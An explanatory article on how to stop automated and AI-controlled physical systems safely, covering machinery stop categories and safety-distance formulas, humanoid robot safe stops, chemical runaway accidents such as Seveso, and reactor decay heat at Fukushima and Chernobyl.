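# Halting AI-controlled physical systems that lack a safe stopped state

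## What it means to stop an automated physical system

An automated physical system is a machine, vehicle, process plant, medical device or power network in which software or electronics control the motors and valves from moment to moment. The software is now often an AI model trained on data. People need ways to stop such a system because a part may break, a person may step into its path, or its owner may no longer trust the AI. How hard it is to stop the system safely depends mostly on the physics. A conveyor is safe with its power off because the belt halts and the parcels stay where they are, but an aircraft in flight with its engines and autopilot off is still thousands of metres up, and somebody has to fly it to a runway.

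In an automated physical system, the *controller* uses readings from sensors to determine which commands to send to the *actuators*, which are the parts that act on the world, such as motors, valves, brakes and heaters. The *controlled system* is whatever the actuators act on, such as a conveyor belt, an aircraft, the liquid in a chemical reactor or a patient on a ventilator.

An *open-loop* controller sends commands without measuring their effect, as a toaster heats for two minutes whatever the bread looks like. A *closed-loop* controller measures the result and corrects the next command, as a thermostat does. Halting a closed-loop controller removes these corrections, and the consequences depend on how fast the system drifts without them. A house without its thermostat cools over hours, but a two-legged robot can start to topple in well under a second because the corrections kept it upright.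 A committee draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

### Three acts that go by the name of shutdown

"Shutdown" can mean halting the controller, which ends its commands; removing power from the actuators, so they can no longer push, heat or hold; or bringing the controlled system to a safe state, in which it is not about to hurt anyone. On a conveyor or an escalator, one switch does all three. The escalator is the simple case in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of stopping mechanisms in law, because bystanders can see the hazard and stopping the machine adds no danger. For a less simple system, lawyers also have to ask "what kind of stop it can survive".

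Stopping a robot's motion, cutting its power and making it safe can be three different things. Factory robot arms usually stop when brakes halt their joints. A humanoid robot that did the same would become a standing pendulum and fall over, according to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU. Cutting the power may be no better, because it can release whatever the robot is carrying, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots. Schneider Electric, which makes motor drives, lists two official definitions of "safe state" in its glossary, one for the process and one for the drive. A drive that delivers no torque meets the definition for the drive, but the process is unsafe if the load it was lifting is falling.

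A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. When the earthquake of March 2011 shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, Units 1, 2 and 3 shut down automatically, as designed, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). The chain reaction had ended, but the fuel kept giving off heat, and without enough cooling all three cores melted within days.

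Someone may also halt a controller when nothing is physically wrong, for instance because an AI model's permission to act has expired. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes this case from a fault or hazard and warns that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing a robot by withdrawing the authorization at random points and comparing what the robot does with the exit plan its owners approved.

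### What actuators do when commands cease

An actuator that receives no commands may set its output to zero, hold the last value, or move to a preset position. Designers have to choose one of these defaults for each actuator, and none is safe in every situation.

Going to zero suits a conveyor motor or an oven's heating element. It is dangerous in a leg that is carrying a robot's weight.

Preset positions are common in valves. Typically, compressed air holds the valve against a spring, and if the air fails, the spring drives the valve fully open or fully closed. The right position depends on what the pipe carries. In *Control Valve Fail-Safe Modes Explained*, a guide from the valve maker Forbes Marshall, fuel lines to a boiler or furnace get valves that fail closed, because fuel that keeps flowing can explode. Cooling water lines to a chemical reactor get valves that fail open, because without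 cooling, the reaction's own heat can speed it up out of control. The trade publication Control Global lists two other options. The valve can stay in its last position, or it can keep throttling the flow, which in practice requires a reserve of air or power.

A system that holds the last value keeps doing whatever it was doing when commands stopped, so the result depends on when they stop. At Fukushima, this had a good outcome at one reactor and a bad one at another. At Unit 2, operators had started a steam-driven cooling system just before the tsunami cut all power. Its valves stayed open, and the system ran for almost three days although nobody could monitor or control it. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool the reactor's steam in a tank of water and return the condensate without a pump. Before the tsunami arrived, operators had closed a valve on condenser B because the reactor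 was cooling too fast, and without power they could not reopen it.

Condenser A was in use when a preset response stopped it. Its logic circuit was meant to isolate a broken pipe by closing all four valves, and the designers had made the circuit give the same command if it lost its own power. Closing the valves is the safe choice when a pipe has broken. On 11 March no pipe had broken, and the command deprived the reactor of essentially all its cooling. The valves needed power for 20 to 30 seconds to close, so the outcome depended on which electrical supply failed first. The Science Council of Japan estimated in its investigation report, SCJ (2017), that the valves closed almost completely. Because the instruments had also failed, the control room took about three hours to understand fully that the condenser was not working.

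Labels such as "fail-open" also describe only what a valve does when it loses air or power. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020) describes a batch reactor with a fail-open chilled-water valve. The mechanical linkage broke between the valve's actuator and its positioner, the part that receives the control signal. The valve stayed closed while the operator's screen showed a fully open signal. The operator spent seven minutes looking for the problem without finding it and did not open the emergency bypass. The emergency shutdown system then dumped the batch into a containment pit, which caused a release to the environment but no injuries.

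Moving a system toward a safer state can still cause damage. In one common type of reactor, the control rods drift into the core if the compressed air supply is lost, according to training material from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Inserting the rods is the safe direction because they damp the chain reaction, but a slow drift can leave power concentrated in parts of the core and may damage fuel.

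### Safe for how long, and next to what

A *safe state* is a condition of the controlled system in which the risk is acceptable and will stay so for as long as needed. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it more briefly as a state without unreasonable risk. The paper also cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz for the point that a safe state belongs to the controlled object and not to the computer. If a car's computer has halted cleanly, that doesn't show that the car is in a safe state.

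IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants, notes in its definition of a safe state that in some situations the state exists only while something controls the process continuously, for a short or an indefinite time (IEC, 2003). A plant may also have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one.

A patient can safely hang in the arms of a lifting robot for a minute, but not for an hour. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* reports that an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor, holds enough water for about eight hours. If a crew doesn't refill it by then, the reactor will soon be in trouble.

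Whether a stopped system is safe depends just as much on its surroundings. A stationary car that would be safe in a car park is dangerous on a railway crossing. When an automated car pulls over after a fault, other road users may have to adapt to it, so Stolte and colleagues hold that judging whether a safe state is suitable requires looking at the neighbouring systems. A robot's surroundings include the things it has handled. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI agents with bodies, points out that a task can count as successful and still leave a person, an appliance or an object in a dangerous state. For example, if someone halts a household robot after it has turned on a stove, the stove stays on.

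*Process safety time* is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing is done. The industrial users' association EEMUA gives this definition in *Process Safety Time*, following the standard IEC 61508-2, and notes that the safety system should be fast enough even in the worst case. The system has to detect the failure, choose a response and move the actuators within that time.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fallback

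A *fail-safe* design is one in which a failure leads to a safe state without further control. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. For example, Condenser A at Fukushima was fail-safe for a broken pipe, and the chilled-water valve was fail-safe for a loss of air.

A *fail-operational* design keeps the needed function going after a failure. Engineers use it when no safe state is within reach, as in an aircraft far from a runway. They disagree about how much function must survive for a design to count as fail-operational. Kopetz accepts a minimal level of service, while Stolte and colleagues require full performance and use *fail-degraded* for performance that is reduced but still safe.

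Their worked example is a car with electronic steering, in which two motors, A and B, push the same steering rack and a closed-loop controller divides the work between them. If motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism sets its torque to zero. This makes motor A fail-safe, but whether the steering is safe depends on motor B. Suppose the car needs up to 10 units of torque. If motor B can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply only 7, and 7 is enough to drive safely at reduced performance, the steering is fail-degraded. If 7 is too little, the car is unsafe even though motor A shut off as designed.

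A *fallback* is the simpler controller, preset output, manoeuvre or person that takes over when the main controller is gone. It has to work before anyone removes the main controller. On 13 March 2011 the operators of Fukushima's Unit 3 stopped a working cooling system because they doubted that it would last. They planned to lower the reactor's pressure through relief valves and then inject water with a fire pump. The valves did not open, and they could not restart the cooling system. The National Research Council estimates that they had less than two hours before core damage began, and the core went without cooling for over six. The council also doubts that the plan could have worked even if the valves had opened, because the pump was probably too weak to inject water against the rising pressure.

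### Four groups of systems

Physical systems are best grouped by what it takes to make them safe. Some need a *controlled stop*, in which the actuators keep their power so they can bring the system to rest. Machinery standards divide stops into numbered categories in a similar way.

| What makes the system safe | Examples | If someone only cuts the power |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Conveyor, escalator | It halts and stays put |
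| A controlled stop | Heavy spindle, fast robot arm | It may coast on or drop its load |
| A move to another place or condition | Aircraft in flight, car in a motorway lane, robot lifting a patient | It comes to rest in the wrong place, or crashes |
| Control without end | Power grid, patient who cannot breathe unaided | Harm follows unless something else takes over |

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing AI systems, sets out a graduated stop for the robot lifting a patient. The robot slows down and gives up all autonomy beyond what it needs to finish the current action. It then brings the patient to a supported position. The scheme reduces the robot's authority further only after that, and if no handover succeeds in the time allowed, the robot makes a controlled stop. The scheme also allows an immediate power cut at any point if the robot breaches the hardest safety limits. The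 patient may be in mid-air when the power is cut, but the exception is needed because a robot that is crushing someone must not be allowed to finish its task.

Humanoid robots do not fit the table well. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) counts a robot as safely stopped when it is upright, nearly still and in stable contact with the ground. Although this resembles the result of a controlled stop, a robot that balances actively needs control for as long as it stands, so cutting the power undoes the stop. It can stay stopped without power, as the conveyor can, only once it is sitting or lying down.

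A system can move from one group to another as its situation changes. An aircraft is safe with its power off when parked at the gate, but not in flight. A walking robot can change groups within a stride. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) frames the problem as "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" The answer depends on the robot's posture and speed at that instant.

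*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* defines when a humanoid robot can stop safely. When the stop signal arrives, the robot is in some state *s*, and a fixed stopping policy, a learned rule for choosing movements, takes over. T_stop(*s*) is the time until the robot first reaches a safely stopped state, and T_fail(*s*) is the time until it first fails. The robot can stop from *s* only if T_stop(*s*) < T_fail(*s*). Its earlier activity, such as walking or carrying a box, matters only through its effect on *s*. The method estimates from *s* whether the condition holds, and uses that estimate to choose between the stopping policy and a separate policy for falling.

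## Machinery: cutting the power or braking under power

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the actuators lose power at once, and whatever was moving coasts or falls until something else stops it. In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep power while they brake the machine and lose it when the machine is at rest. In a category 2 stop, they brake the machine and keep power afterwards. Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop and categories 1 and 2 controlled stops.

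The current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021, according to IEC's catalogue entry (2026). Europe adopted the amendment only in 2025, and the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), gives April 2028 as the deadline for withdrawing national standards that conflict with it. JVL's motor manual, *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, quotes an earlier edition that already had all three categories. American builders find them in NFPA 79, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) explains.

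In many machines the stop now happens inside the *drive*, the electronics that feed the motor. Drive makers offer a standard safety function for each category.

| Category | Power to the actuators | Drive function | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Yes |
| 1 | On during braking, then off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Yes |
| 2 | On during braking and afterwards | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | No |

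With safe torque off, the drive stays connected to the mains but can no longer make the motor turn. A running motor coasts, so the name can mislead people. Schneider Electric warns in a drive manual that the function exists to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor.

Safe stop 1 brakes the motor, then applies safe torque off. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* lists two versions, SS1-r and SS1-t. In SS1-r the drive monitors how the motor slows down. In SS1-t it cuts the torque after a preset time, whether or not the motor has stopped. Safe stop 2 brakes the motor and then holds it in position under power, while a monitor checks that it stays there.

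### What an emergency stop has to do

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, according to a European standard quoted by JVL. Category 2 is excluded because the motor remains under speed or position control after it has stopped, as the equipment maker Eaton points out. Only the controller then keeps the machine at rest, and a controller fault could set it moving while somebody has a hand inside. Category 2 is for ordinary pauses. Control Design gives the example of a machine whose hydraulic oil has to keep circulating.

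The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends on a risk assessment, which compares the hazards of letting the machine coast with those of keeping it powered. A cold rolling mill holds metal sheet under high tension, and according to a Control Design article, a sudden power cut leaves the tension in the sheet, which may then break. A category 1 stop lets the drives release the tension gradually. In a fire, the same article recommends category 0 because the power is part of the danger. If friction stops a machine immediately, category 1 adds little benefit, and the braking electronics add another possible point of failure.

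ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) sets the rules for the emergency stop itself. The 2015 edition is still current and has been under periodic review since October 2025. The standard requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode, as long as it does not interfere with other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop must last until a person resets it by hand. Resetting must not restart the machine, so after pulling the button back out, someone must give a separate start command.

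ISO treats the emergency stop as a *complementary* measure, so a builder may not fit a stop button in place of a guard. An emergency stop helps only after somebody has noticed the danger and reached the button.

ISO 13850 also requires the stop to end hazardous movement "without creating additional hazards". That may mean choosing a suitable braking rate, the right stop category or a fixed shutdown sequence. Another clause requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the consequences. A passer-by who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine can press it without knowing anything about the machine, because the designer has already worked out what will happen. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

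### How stopping time becomes distance

A heavy rotor might coast for 10 seconds without power but stop in 1 second if its drive brakes it. Stopping in a tenth of the time takes roughly ten times the torque, so the shaft and its mountings have to be strong enough to withstand it. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, triggers the stop when somebody walks through it. The curtain has to be far enough from the rotor that the rotor stops before the person can reach it.

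ISO 13855 gives the distance. In the form engineers used for years, it is

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance from the curtain to the hazard in millimetres, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from breaking the beam to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through before the curtain notices it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K as 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. The walking figure is enough if the distance comes out above 500 mm. For a curtain that can detect objects *d* millimetres across, C is 8 × (*d* − 14).

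Assume that the curtain detects 30 mm objects, so C is 128 mm, and that the sensors and electronics take 0.1 seconds to react.

- **Category 0, coasting:** S = 1,600 × 10.1 + 128 = 16,288 mm, or about 16.3 metres.
- **Category 1, braking:** S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm, or about 1.9 metres.

Few factories can leave 16 metres of floor empty around a machine. A builder who had to use category 0 would probably replace the light curtain with a door that stays locked until the rotor has stopped.

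The 1.9 metres are enough only if the brakes work. Schneider Electric warns in the drive manual that the drive's controlled stop has no safety-rated monitoring and will not perform as defined during a power outage or after a detected error. The rotor would then coast, and someone who walked through the curtain just as the power failed would reach it after about 1.2 seconds, almost nine seconds before it stopped. The builder therefore needs either a brake that works without mains power or a distance based on the coasting time.

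ISO (2024) has since replaced the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and the formula is now S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. The trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation explains that D_DS is the former C, which engineers now calculate separately for reaching over, under and through the beams. Pilz describes Z as a supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that lose torque. Engineers who measure T instead of calculating it must use the highest of ten measurements. The new edition also adds a term for hazards that move towards the person, which matters for mobile robots.

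### Machines that drop things

A rotor without power stays where it is, but a hoist's load or the vertical axis of a milling machine can fall. The usual remedy is a brake that an electromagnet holds open. If the power fails, the magnet releases the brake and a spring clamps it onto the shaft. The brake takes a moment to close, so the motor should hold the load until the brake has closed, which makes this a category 1 stop. A separate part of the standard, IEC 60204-32, covers hoisting machines and was last revised in 2023.

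An electromagnetic gripper drops its workpiece when it loses current. ISO 13850 allows for this in a note that magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep operating during an emergency stop. The button then stops the motion but leaves the magnet on. The magnet would still lose current in a power cut, so a gripper that carries heavy parts over people needs a battery, or a permanent magnet that uses current only to release the part.

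These machines are manageable because the spring and the permanent magnet hold the load without power or a controller, but a two-legged robot has no equivalent part.

### Legged and humanoid robots

Existing safety standards do not cover this problem. A notice from the British standards body BSI about a proposed new standard lists the gaps. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

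The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, which means that consultation on the draft has begun. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, development started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A parallel European adoption began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it doesn't cover household robots or robots that a person steers the whole time. A planned second part will cover fitting the robots into a workplace.

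Engineers at Siemens have tried to find out how far the existing machinery rules can be applied to humanoid robots. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), they put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it picked up and put down a small cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own walking software brought it to a balanced stand.

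They compared this with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, which has a calculated dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 136 million hours. Engineers can calculate that rate because the last component in the system is a pair of monitored switches that cut the power. In the humanoid's cell, the last component is the walking software, and nobody has a failure rate for it. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe.

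They also tested what happens if the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because twelve successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22 percent.

The stopping time also determines how much room such a robot needs. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1 second for the robot itself to stop. A person at walking speed covers roughly 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the short side of their cell even before adding C. Their total appears to include the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the message takes 192 milliseconds, the longest the system allows before declaring the connection lost, the total is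 nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 metres. A robot walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second could add another half metre or so.

Even this distance applies only if the robot stays on its feet. ISO 13855 excludes "gravity falls" from its scope (ISO, 2024), so the formula does not account for a robot that topples. A falling robot can hit someone about as far away as the robot is tall, and farther if it was walking. An exclusion distance for a humanoid should therefore account for both stopping and falling.

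Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced stand to a category 1 stop, but note that they have not verified this. Because the motors have to stay on, it looks more like a category 2 stop, which the rules forbid for emergencies. A controlled crouch would fit the rules better. The robot would lower itself under power until it could rest without balancing, and the motors could then switch off, making it a true category 1 stop. But crouching takes time, and the joints would keep moving near the person whose presence triggered the stop.

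A guarded fall is the last resort for a robot that can no longer stay upright. Ding and colleagues cite research on softer falls going back to 2002, but that work was meant to limit damage and did not produce a certifiable stop.

### When the braking depends on a learned controller

Braking harder usually stops a machine sooner, but a walking robot that stops too hard can tip over. Ding and colleagues explain that its stopping time also depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first. They conclude that engineers should base the separation distance on the mid-step case. If the robot uses a learned controller, retraining may change how it stops, so engineers would have to measure the stopping time again after a software update.

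An emergency stop can also cause an accident. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens recorded a G1 humanoid robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They then simulated an emergency stop from many moments of the task. When they sampled the moments evenly, about 35 percent of the stops ended in a collision or a fall. Stops during steady walking were mostly safe. The failures occurred mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, because the stopping policy returned the arms to a default posture with no information about what was around them.

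The researchers trained a neural network to recognise these moments in advance, so that the robot could stop before it entered one. On recordings from five new runs of the real robot, the network identified 94.1 percent of the unsafe moments but raised a false alarm in 30 percent of the safe ones. In simulation, it identified 88.8 percent of unsafe moments with the usual floor friction and 74.7 percent with more friction, because the feet gripped where they would normally have slipped a little, and the robot's momentum made it trip.

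They argue that the network can meet SIL 2, the second of four grades of reliability for safety functions, because at its most cautious setting it caught over 99 percent of unsafe moments in simulation. The argument is weak because the network also rejected 38 percent of safe moments at that setting, and a score on simulated examples does not account for failures of the robot's sensors, motors or computer. Five months later, three of the same Siemens researchers were more careful, writing with Ding and colleagues that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

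A more basic problem is that the button no longer takes control away from the software. In the Siemens cell, the same software controls both walking and stopping. If an operator presses the button because the robot is walking erratically, the command goes to the malfunctioning program, which then has to keep the robot balanced until someone supports it or the battery runs down. Process plants keep their protective hardware independent to avoid relying on a malfunctioning controller.

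A separate button that cuts the power would work even if the software had failed. But the operator would have to decide in a second or two whether a falling robot was worse than a moving one, and ISO 13850 requires a design that leaves nobody with that kind of decision. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the walking speed low enough for the robot to recover its balance, limiting how often it has to make a safety stop, and physically protecting people in case it falls.

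## Chemical, nuclear and fusion processes that stay dangerous after they stop

A robot that falls over comes to rest within a second or two, but a chemical or nuclear reactor can become more dangerous for hours after its operators stop it, because the material inside can keep producing heat. *Decay Heat*, a US Department of Energy training text, explains that a coal or gas power plant makes no more heat once the fire is out, and its hot metal stores relatively little. But a half-finished chemical batch still contains material that can react, with or without commands, and nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat for years. In fusion experiments, the danger comes instead from the large electric current in the hot gas, because the energy in that current has to go somewhere when the current ends.

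### How a chemical batch runs away

Many industrial reactions give off heat, and they speed up as they get hotter. The rate is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E is the energy that molecules need to react. Over the temperatures that matter in a reactor, the rate rises almost exponentially, doubling with every 10 °C by a common rule of thumb.

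Cooling doesn't keep pace with the heat from the reaction, because it rises only linearly with the batch's temperature, T. A water-cooled wall removes heat at the rate U × A × (T − T_c), where A is the wall's area, T_c is the cooling water's temperature and U measures how easily heat passes between the batch and the water.

Suppose a batch at 100 °C produces 10 kW of heat, and cooling water at 80 °C removes 1 kW for every degree the batch is hotter than the water.

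| Batch temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 5 kW | 10 kW |
| 100 °C | 10 kW | 20 kW |
| 110 °C | 20 kW | 30 kW |
| 120 °C | 40 kW | 40 kW |
| 130 °C | 80 kW | 50 kW |
| 140 °C | 160 kW | 60 kW |

A batch that starts below 120 °C settles at about 83 °C, where heat production and removal balance. Above 120 °C, it goes into *thermal runaway*, in which it heats up and the excess heat grows with every degree.

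Stirring keeps bringing hot liquid to the cold wall, so if the stirrer stops, the same cooling water removes less heat. In this example, once removal drops below about 0.47 kW per degree, the batch produces more heat than it loses at every temperature, so it runs away even from 83 °C.

A runaway can also start very slowly. Suppose the cooling fails completely while the batch is at 83 °C. The batch weighs 5 tonnes and needs about 10 megajoules to warm by one degree. It warms by about 1 °C in the first hour and about 5 °C in the first four. The first 10 degrees take 6.5 hours, and each further 10 degrees takes half as long as the previous 10. These times add up to at most 13 hours, and before then either the reactants run out or the vessel bursts. An operator who checked the batch during the first few hours could easily conclude that it was stable.

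### Seveso: a batch left for the weekend

*Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016) describes how the ICMESA factory near Milan made trichlorophenol, an ingredient for a disinfectant, and how the process went wrong. Workers heated the chemicals in a 10,000-litre reactor, distilled off the solvent and then quenched the batch with a large excess of cold water. The operating procedures allowed them to shut down the reactor only before removing any solvent, or after removing all of it and quenching the batch.

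The Icmesa chemical factory near Seveso, Italy, closed for the weekend when the shift ended at 6 a.m. on Saturday 10 July 1976. The workers had removed only 15 percent of the solvent from a batch when they shut down the reactor, leaving the batch without stirring or active cooling. At about 12:37 p.m. a bursting disc, a plate that gives way before the vessel does, ruptured, and vapour escaped for some twenty minutes, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. The cloud contained a highly toxic dioxin and contaminated about 1,800 hectares in and around Seveso. The authorities eventually evacuated 736 people.

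For some years investigators could not explain what had started the runaway. The reaction responsible begins at about 220 °C, and the batch was well below that when the workers left (Hailwood gives 158 °C in one passage and 185 °C in another). In 1981 Theofanous proposed an explanation. The factory heated the reactor with superheated steam, and the batch filled only about a third of the vessel. The bare wall above the liquid was at around 300 °C. Experiments indicated that, without stirring, heat radiating from the wall could bring a thin layer at the surface to 220–230 °C, hot enough to start the reaction.

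Turning off the steam had therefore left a source of heat in place, and turning off the stirrer had let that heat collect in one layer. The simple heat balance would not have shown this because it assumes a uniform temperature throughout the batch, which is only true while the stirrer is running. The Italian prosecutors said that nobody had ever left the reactor in this condition before, and no one disputed this, so the workers had stopped the process in an untested state.

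### Stirrers that stop, and stirrers that start again

A 2012 accident at a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Japan began with a shutdown that was working. Hailwood reports that a steam supply problem forced the plant to stop. An interlock, an automatic safety circuit, replaced the reactor's air supply with nitrogen and turned on emergency cooling water, while the stirring continued. About 70 minutes later, staff found that the temperature had not dropped and released the interlock to return to the normal cooling water. This also stopped the nitrogen and the stirring.

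The upper part of the liquid had no cooling coil. Without stirring, it grew hotter as an organic peroxide broke down, while the lower part continued to cool. A thermometer placed only in the lower part would have shown normal cooling. An hour and a half after the staff released the interlock, the peroxide began to break down faster. The relief valve opened but could not keep the pressure down, and the reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 21.

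Restarting a stirrer can be just as dangerous. At a Hoechst plant in Frankfurt in 1993, workers added two reactants without stirring them, and the expected reaction didn't start. When somebody switched on the stirrer about two hours later, the accumulated reactants mixed and immediately began a runaway reaction, which released almost 10 tonnes of a possible carcinogen through the relief valve. A controller that restarts a stirrer after an interruption could cause the same kind of accident, so turning everything back on is no safer as a general rule than turning everything off.

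Starting and stopping account for a large share of accidents in process plants. The *Safety Digest* of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) attributes two findings to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body: most process incidents occur during start-up, and incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The second figure probably compares totals. If it were a rate per hour, start-ups would have to take up more than a sixth of a plant's operating life to produce most of the incidents, and the CSB says they take up only a small part.

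There is less evidence on shutdowns alone. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) reports a 2010 study of oil refineries in which half of the incidents occurred during "startups, shutdowns, and other events that are infrequent". The reason given is that these periods involve many non-routine procedures. That would apply more strongly to an emergency stop, which comes without warning and may interrupt a step halfway.

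### Decay heat

When a uranium nucleus splits, it leaves radioactive fragments that release heat as they decay. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fragments continue to release heat afterward because no command can stop their decay.

The Way-Wigner formula estimates this *decay heat*. *Fundamentals of Nuclear Reactor Physics* (2008), a textbook, gives it in the form

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

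where P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds.

For a reactor that has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, T is about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds, so the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Their difference, multiplied by 0.0622, is 0.0101, or about 1 percent of full power. That is roughly 30 MW, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour.

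| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW |

The first row agrees with *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026), which puts decay heat at 6 to 7 percent of total reactor power, or 180 to 210 MW for a core of this size. The later values are rougher. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that formulas of this kind tend to overestimate decay heat, by up to a factor of two, and are generally useful only for the first few days. An overestimate is the safer error when deciding how much cooling to provide.

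After a reactor shuts down, its decay heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. The heat drops by five-sixths between the first second and the first hour, but the core still needs cooling after a month. The crew therefore cannot turn off the pumps shortly after shutdown.

### Fukushima: the stop worked and the cooling did not

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, sums up the design philosophy of a nuclear plant as "Shutting down, Cooling down, Confining inside". In March 2011, Units 1 to 3 shut down automatically, and at first the cooling went as planned. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, but according to TEPCO's *Accident Review*, emergency diesel generators started by themselves and kept the cooling going.

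The tsunami arrived within the hour. It flooded the diesel generators, the electrical panels and the seawater cooling pumps, and left the site with one working diesel generator, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The backup cooling systems, such as Unit 1's isolation condensers, could run without the main alternating-current supply but still needed direct current. Units 1 to 3 lost direct current too, and TEPCO reports that the backup systems failed one after another.

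By then each of the three cores was producing only about 1 percent of its full power, but that was enough to melt them all. An inspector who had checked only whether the reactors obeyed the stop command would have passed the plant, even though its cooling depended on equipment that one flood could disable.

### Chernobyl: a stop command that first added power

At Chernobyl in April 1986, the shutdown itself probably helped destroy the reactor. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, an IAEA advisory group reconstructed how this happened.

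*Reactivity* measures whether a chain reaction is growing or dying out. A control rod contains a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing it into the core lowers the reactivity. In the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, most rods also had a length of graphite attached below the absorber. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, and it was there to keep water out of the space the absorber left when operators raised the rod. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started to descend, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom of the core before the absorber had got far in, so reactivity there briefly rose.

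The operators were running a test at about 200 MW, a small fraction of full power, and had withdrawn almost all the rods. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, they pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later the power was above 530 MW and rising. The rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully, and the operating log records that they stopped before reaching the bottom.

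The advisory group calls the effect of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but does not claim to know what started the surge. The coolant pumps were slowing down at the time, which let more steam form in the core, and in an RBMK under those conditions more steam meant more reactivity. Whatever started the surge, the reactor needed 18 seconds to stop and had only a few, so it did not meet the condition for stopping a humanoid robot, T_stop < T_fail.

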